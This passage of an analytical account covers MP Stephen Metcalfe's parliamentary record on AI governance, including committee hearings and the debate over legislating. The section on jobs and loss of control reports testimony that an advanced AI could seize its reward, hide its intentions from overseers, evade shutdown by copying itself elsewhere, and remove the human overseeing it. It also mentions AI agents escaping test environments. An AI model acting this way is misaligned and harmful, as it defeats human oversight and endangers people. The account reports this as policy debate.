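Two days later, on 15 November, Saqib Bhatti, who had just become a technology minister, answered a question about election interference. Metcalfe then asked what discussions Bhatti or his department had held about making the public more aware of AI's effects on society. He also wanted people to understand that "not all content, harmful or otherwise, might be what it seems".

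Bhatti pointed to the "immense coverage" of the Bletchley summit, which he said had also focused on frontier risks. He described the government's approach as pragmatic, proportionate and contextual, and said the declaration that 28 countries and the EU signed there was an opportunity to use AI for people's benefit while remaining wary of the risks. He mentioned no discussions about public awareness and no plan to improve it. News coverage of a summit on the most advanced models might make people more aware of AI in general, but it would hardly help a voter recognise a faked recording of a politician.

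Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2023) lists this exchange under the Cabinet Office, probably by mistake, because Bhatti was a minister in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The site also lists under the Cabinet Office a session of 21 February 2024, in which Metcalfe asked the science minister, Andrew Griffith, about diversity in science and engineering.

Metcalfe had long been interested in how the public felt about AI. On a local radio programme on 23 February, probably in 2023, he asked a panel of young people whether the spread of AI made them fearful or hopeful, according to Stephen Metcalfe MP. His later question to Bhatti at the February 2024 forum, about a body to check information, went beyond public awareness, since somebody would have to set up such a body and decide what it could do.

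Both of Metcalfe's November exchanges concerned how people would encounter AI, as benefit claimants or as voters. He did not ask about frontier models or a new AI law. Two exchanges in one week are a small sample from seven years of specialising in the subject, but they fit his articles well. In his question about fraud, he asked a minister to account for the safeguards on a particular use of AI, whereas in his articles he had usually said only that risks needed attention.

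### Debates in which he did not speak

Metcalfe did not speak in the Commons debate of 29 June 2023, at which Gideon described the Dutch case. Warman, by then a backbencher, had secured the debate and said the House had never held a general debate on AI before. Two of Metcalfe's colleagues on the science committee took part. Greg Clark, its Conservative chair, thought there was time to get regulation right, "but not much time". Labour's Dawn Butler wanted legally binding rules and a digital bill of rights.

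Warman's own position was closer to the one in Metcalfe's articles. He was optimistic about AI, keen on skills, and thought the country largely did not need new legislation. But he was more specific than Metcalfe, suggesting that the law could require AI-generated videos to carry watermarks. That would have been one practical answer to the worry about misleading content that Metcalfe raised that November.

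Warman also talked about warehouses that record their workers' temperature and movements, from which an employer might work out that somebody was pregnant. Metcalfe visited Amazon's site in Tilbury, Essex, on behalf of APPG AI. In comments posted on Stephen Metcalfe MP, he praised the company for investing its profits in AI and admired a control system that could deliver more than a million parcels a day. He did not mention staff monitoring or ask for any rules on it.

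He was also absent from the exchanges on 9 November 2023, when the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, reported to MPs on the Bletchley summit. Clark asked her about new legislation. The AI White Paper had said that the government expected to legislate to make regulators pay "due regard" to its principles, but the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned bills, had included no such measure. Clark asked Donelan to think again before the election. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023) records that she agreed the government would "eventually have to legislate" but said it should understand the risks first. Metcalfe put his question to Stride four days later.

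The official record lists only those who spoke. Metcalfe may have sat through either session, or tried to speak without the chair calling him, so his silence is poor evidence that he lacked interest. But he passed up, or missed, two good opportunities to tell the House whether he wanted a law.

A third came on 23 May 2024, a week before Parliament dissolved, when Bhatti made a statement on the AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies had promised at the summit not to release models if the risks were too high. Sir Chris Bryant, for Labour, asked what legal force the planned risk thresholds would have in the UK, and Bhatti confirmed that the agreements were voluntary. Metcalfe did not speak, but a fellow Conservative, Sir John Hayes, returned to the subject of Metcalfe's earlier question to Bhatti. Hayes said that the internet had blurred the line between truth and fiction, and that AI could go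 further and "alter our very grasp of reality". This time, according to StreetGuide's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), Bhatti could point to the Online Safety Act 2023, which covers illegal content whether or not AI produced it. Much of the misleading content that worried Metcalfe, however, would be legal.

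## His questioning of witnesses in the Commons inquiry into AI governance

Metcalfe could follow up a minister's answer only once in the Commons chamber, but on the science committee he could ask several questions in a row. The committee's inquiry into the governance of AI let him question witnesses over nearly a year. It opened on 20 October 2022, five days before Metcalfe rejoined the committee, and the final report was published on 28 May 2024. According to UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, the inquiry aimed to examine how effective AI governance was and what the government proposed to do about it.

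Public hearings began on 25 January 2023. The transcript, the Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), opens with Metcalfe declaring that he co-chaired APPG AI. He declared this again on 22 February, when Microsoft, Google and BT gave evidence. Microsoft had sponsored the group in 2020 and BT was a supporter by September 2023, but Metcalfe did not mention sponsors. He put the same questions to all three companies, and nothing in the exchanges suggests that he favoured Microsoft or BT.

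UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcripts* lists nine transcripts for the inquiry. The committee numbered its questions consecutively across the hearings, up to 822. Metcalfe accounts for 30 of these, at four hearings in January, February, November and December 2023, though a few of the 30 are comments rather than questions. He also attended other hearings.

### Jobs and loss of control

The first witnesses were Michael Osborne, professor of machine learning at Oxford, and Michael Cohen, a doctoral student there. Metcalfe first asked about jobs (Q17–19). He said he had started the group because AI might replace his constituents at work, but that six or seven years later it had only augmented what people did. He asked for a specific example of AI replacing someone. Cohen had none, and instead cited what happened to horses after the invention of the combustion engine. "We're a bit more flexible,"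 Metcalfe replied. Cohen agreed that AI could not yet do what people do, but he did not expect it to encroach gradually. Osborne then gave the example of fashion brands paying for computer-generated models.

Cohen warned mainly about AI that outperforms people at almost every task. Developers train many systems with rewards, much as an owner trains a dog with treats, and a dog that finds the treat cupboard no longer needs to obey. Cohen argued that a sufficiently capable system would likewise seize control of its reward and defend it against people, which could kill everyone. He did not think all AI carried this risk. He wanted rules aimed at systems that make long-term plans using a learned model of the world, and these rules would leave most commercially useful AI alone.

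Metcalfe was sceptical (Q35–36). He accepted that a "black box" system was hard to explain, but asked whether developers could instead test that it behaved repeatably or predictably. If it went wrong, he asked, "surely we can just pull the plug?" Cohen said that people could do so today, but that a much cleverer system would avoid raising alarm while they still could, and might copy itself to a machine that nobody knew about. Metcalfe called this "an unrealistic scenario" and returned to repeatability. Cohen replied that repeatability was useful in some settings, but that testing a system would not help much against a true catastrophe.

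Cohen made the stronger argument in this exchange. Repeatability means a system does the same thing in the same conditions, but he was worried about a system that could detect when its conditions had changed. Osborne endorsed everything Cohen had said. By 2026, AI agents had broken out of test environments. This is far short of the catastrophe Cohen described, but it makes his point about copying harder to dismiss.

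Four weeks later Metcalfe put a similar scenario to the companies himself. In the Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) for 22 February, he observed that science fiction tends to become fact and asked whether anyone should worry about where AI is heading (Q134). Hugh Milward of Microsoft was not worried, because he saw AI as a co-pilot rather than an autopilot. Adrian Joseph of BT was "uncomfortably excited". Jen Gennai, who led Google's responsible innovation team, was also excited, provided there were guardrails.

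This time Metcalfe pressed the witnesses, saying that "with all due respect—which obviously always means that there is none", their answers covered only the foreseeable future (Q135). He asked what people should do now to avoid regret in 50 years. He suggested that an AI system might decide that the human overseeing it was the obstacle and remove that person, and asked whether anyone was thinking about this.

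Milward recommended lasting principles like those Mary Warnock's inquiry drew up for human embryology. Gennai described consulting outside experts and planning for future scenarios, and Joseph wanted more international cooperation. These were sensible ways to think about the problem, but none of the three said how a company would stop such a system. When Metcalfe's colleague Katherine Fletcher asked about switching off long-term planning algorithms, Milward said he did not know what one was.

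Metcalfe may not have changed his mind since January. He could have doubted that a disaster would happen and still wanted the companies to have a plan for it.

On 8 November 2023, a week after the Bletchley summit, Metcalfe questioned Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, and Emran Mian, a senior official in the technology department. Governments had just agreed with leading companies to test new models before release. In his best technical question, Metcalfe asked whether a model might learn from the testers, who would know things about weapons or cyber-attacks that the companies did not (Q664–665).

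The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) for that day records Clifford's answer that ChatGPT used what a person typed during a session but did not carry it over to the next. He said that "fine-tuning", in which someone trains an existing model further on specialised data, could add dangerous knowledge, so governments needed to test a model in every form that the public would get. Metcalfe pointed out that the tests must not help a bad actor. Clifford then disclosed that the government's agreements with companies included "logging-free access", under which developers would not use the testers' inputs in any future model.

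Metcalfe ended that hearing by asking whether AI might become sentient (Q752). Clifford said that nobody knew how to make a conscious machine, but that people did know how to make an intelligent one, meaning one that achieves goals in uncertain conditions. Some experts thought human-level AI was possible within the decade. Clifford also thought that sentience hardly affected the harm AI could do, since someone killed by a robot would not care whether it was conscious. Metcalfe replied, "Absolutely." In January he had told Cohen that there was nothing intelligent about AI.

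### Regulators' powers and capacity

Metcalfe spent more time on whether regulators could cope with AI. At the January hearing he asked Katherine Holden of techUK, the technology trade association, and Manish Patel, chief executive of the healthcare company Jiva.ai, what governments should consider when regulating AI (Q82). Holden supported the government's plan to rely on existing regulators, as long as they had enough capacity and worked together. Patel wanted stricter rules for systems approaching human-like intelligence than for simple predictive tools, and thought regulation should begin when a product left the laboratory.

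Metcalfe asked whether regulators had the expertise and the staff. Patel, who knew the medicines regulator best, said that regulator had the expertise but too few people and resources (Q83). Metcalfe concluded that the country needed to build expert capacity. Patel agreed, but preferred borrowing specialists from universities to hiring hundreds of new officials. Holden said small companies struggled with overlapping guidance, and proposed mapping the existing rules to find duplication and gaps.

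Metcalfe asked whether one department or regulator should take charge to avoid gaps (Q85). Holden preferred the mixed system, with a body such as the government's Office for AI bringing the right regulators together. Metcalfe did not argue for a single regulator and moved on to live facial recognition. He said people usually discussed it in negative terms, but it might find an abducted child in a football crowd (Q86). He added that he was not suggesting a roll-out. Holden agreed that there were narrow uses worth keeping. Osborne had suggested that morning that Parliament consider banning police use of the technology, and Dawn Butler soon brought up an American whom police had jailed for almost a week over a robbery he was nowhere near.

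Holden's mapping exercise resembles the "gap analysis" of regulators' powers that the committee later recommended. Metcalfe's questions gave her the chance to explain it, but he deserves little credit for the idea because techUK had already put it to the government.

In November he asked Mian why the government was disbanding some of its advisory bodies on AI (Q751). Mian talked about the importance of outside expertise but did not explain the closures, and Metcalfe went on to his question about sentience. Clark followed up and established that the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which APPG AI had once wanted as a watchdog, had been abolished. Mian thought this was simply because the members' terms had ended. Clark remarked that members would normally be replaced when that happened.

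On 13 December, Sarah Munby, permanent secretary to the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said that about 120 of the department's roughly 2,000 staff worked full-time on AI. Metcalfe then asked Donelan what training the others received (Q779). Munby cited seven hours of data training for every civil servant and a range of other courses. She did not say how many staff had learned anything about AI in particular, and Metcalfe did not ask.

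### What companies should disclose

Metcalfe was readier to ask technology companies what they wanted from the government than what the government should require of them. At the end of the February session he invited each company to make one request and to name countries worth copying or avoiding (Q143). Milward called the EU a model of how not to regulate. Joseph was less dismissive of the EU, recommended Singapore, and asked for help to build large language models in Britain. Gennai pointed to international standards bodies, and Metcalfe replied, "Perfect." Butler had asked the same witnesses the harder question of whether society could risk letting companies regulate themselves.

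He asked more searching questions of two academics who appeared next, Nigel Shadbolt of Oxford and Wendy Hall of Southampton. Shadbolt had written that those who collect data should not monopolise it. Metcalfe asked whether big technology companies were as committed to openness as public bodies, and whether the government needed to intervene (Q156–157). Shadbolt called progress "mixed", stressed incentives and praised OpenSAFELY, which lets researchers analyse sensitive NHS records without removing them from secure systems.

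Metcalfe also asked whether a developer could make an algorithm transparent without giving away trade secrets (Q159). Shadbolt thought so, because a company could describe what its algorithm does without revealing how it had optimised it, or could show that it met a set of benchmarks. His answer weakens a common commercial objection to disclosure rules. Hall added that companies were training chatbots on other people's creative work, and that artists had already begun to sue.

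In November Metcalfe asked whether people had a right to know when the government was using AI on them, and whether telling them should be mandatory (Q750). Mian had not thought deeply about it, but said AI was often a hidden layer in a service, and that safe and trustworthy results mattered more than telling people it was there. Clifford agreed, and Metcalfe did not pursue the question. One of the White Paper's own principles was that people should be able to challenge harmful decisions. That is difficult if they don't know that software helped to make them, although disclosure matters less for something like a spam filter.

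The last subject he raised in the inquiry was misleading content in elections. On 13 December, a month after raising the subject of public awareness in the chamber, he asked Donelan whether there was a campaign to make people more sceptical of what they saw and heard (Q815–816). She gave a fuller answer than he had received in the chamber, warning that too much of this could lead people to switch off all news. She mentioned the media literacy work under the Online Safety Act and teaching the next generation, but no campaign.

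### The dispute over a law before the election

The committee's interim report of August 2023 set out twelve challenges for AI governance. According to SCL's *Science, Innovation and Technology Committee issues interim report on governance AI* (2023), the committee feared that the pace of the technology would leave regulation "irretrievably behind". The committee supported using existing regulators, but recommended a narrowly focused AI bill in the King's Speech that November. The speech included neither that bill nor the "due regard" duty on regulators that the White Paper had foreseen.

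Clark and his Conservative colleague Tracey Crouch questioned Mian about this the next day. Clark argued that this was the last legislative programme before the election, so a regulator that lacked a power might have to wait until 2025 to get it. The government had recently given Ofcom new powers over online content and was legislating to strengthen the competition authority. Clark also thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if no other regulator's powers needed changing. He asked whether the Electoral Commission could deal with deepfakes, and Mian could not tell him.

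Mian replied that the government had seen no evidence that regulators lacked powers, and that the Information Commissioner was already taking action over AI under data protection law. Mian added that Parliament was updating the law in other ways, and called the decision not to go further "really finely balanced". Clifford argued that, outside the most advanced models, AI mostly increases the scale of familiar problems, so regulators needed skills and staff more than powers. Clark accepted that regulators might have the powers they needed, but said it was "worth checking that rather than assuming it".

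On 9 November Donelan told Clark in the chamber that a law should wait. His committee wrote to her the next day, and she replied on 24 November. She explained her reasons more fully on 13 December, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). She said that new models would arrive within six months, whereas a law took about a year, and that a rushed law could stifle innovation, as some EU countries feared theirs would. She added that the AI Safety Institute could already test models, while the EU's equivalent would not be fully working for two or three years.

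These are decent reasons for delaying a broad law on advanced AI, but weaker ones for rejecting the single-clause bill Clark was proposing. He asked how requiring regulators to have regard to the government's own principles would stifle innovation (Q758). Donelan said that regulators already had to obey the law, and that it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on that aspect alone. She never explained what harm that would do. The duty concerned regulators' existing work, so it did not depend on understanding the next generation of models.

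Metcalfe sided with Donelan. He had hinted at this view on 8 November, when he called legislation "very tricky" and doubted that there was still as much agreement on the need for it as when the inquiry began (Q748). He cited Randall Davis, an academic at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had told the committee on its September visit that existing regulation already covered nearly everything. Metcalfe added that AI was a tool, a means to an end.

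On 13 December, after a slightly late declaration of his APPG AI post, Metcalfe said the government had been "right not to bring legislation forward in the King's Speech" (Q781). He was "quite pleased", because "it is not clear yet what we are trying to legislate". He complained that people were calling for a law without saying what should be in it.

This is the clearest statement of his view on an AI law, and it contradicts the main recommendation of his own committee's interim report. His reason is also puzzling, because Clark had described a specific bill to Donelan earlier in the same hearing. Metcalfe may have been thinking of the broader law that Donelan expected eventually, whose contents she admitted nobody had decided. If so, his complaint was fair but did not address the bill Clark had described.

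Metcalfe thought delaying a law was correct "at the moment", but did not rule one out for good. He suggested that the EU's approach of sorting AI tools by risk had potential, and asked whether waiting would give the EU and the United States an advantage. Donelan called the EU's categories "quite a blunt tool" and said that Britain was leading. Metcalfe did not press her on either point.

### The final report

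The committee published its final report two days before Parliament dissolved. Wired-Gov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, a copy of the committee's announcement, says that the committee still thought the sector-by-sector approach was right and addressed its recommendations to whoever won the election. The committee wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if it found gaps in regulators' powers. It also thought the £10 million that the government had offered regulators was clearly not enough, a concern similar to the one Metcalfe had raised about capacity at the first hearing.

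He could have accepted this report more easily than the interim one, because it called for new law only if a gap was found. The hearings contain no formal dissent from him on either report, but any dissent would be in the minutes, because select committees settle their reports in private and record votes there. Members also put their names to agreed reports without supporting every line, so what he said to Donelan is much better evidence of his views than either report.

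The government replied to both reports. The reply to the second came from Labour ministers, after Metcalfe had lost his seat.
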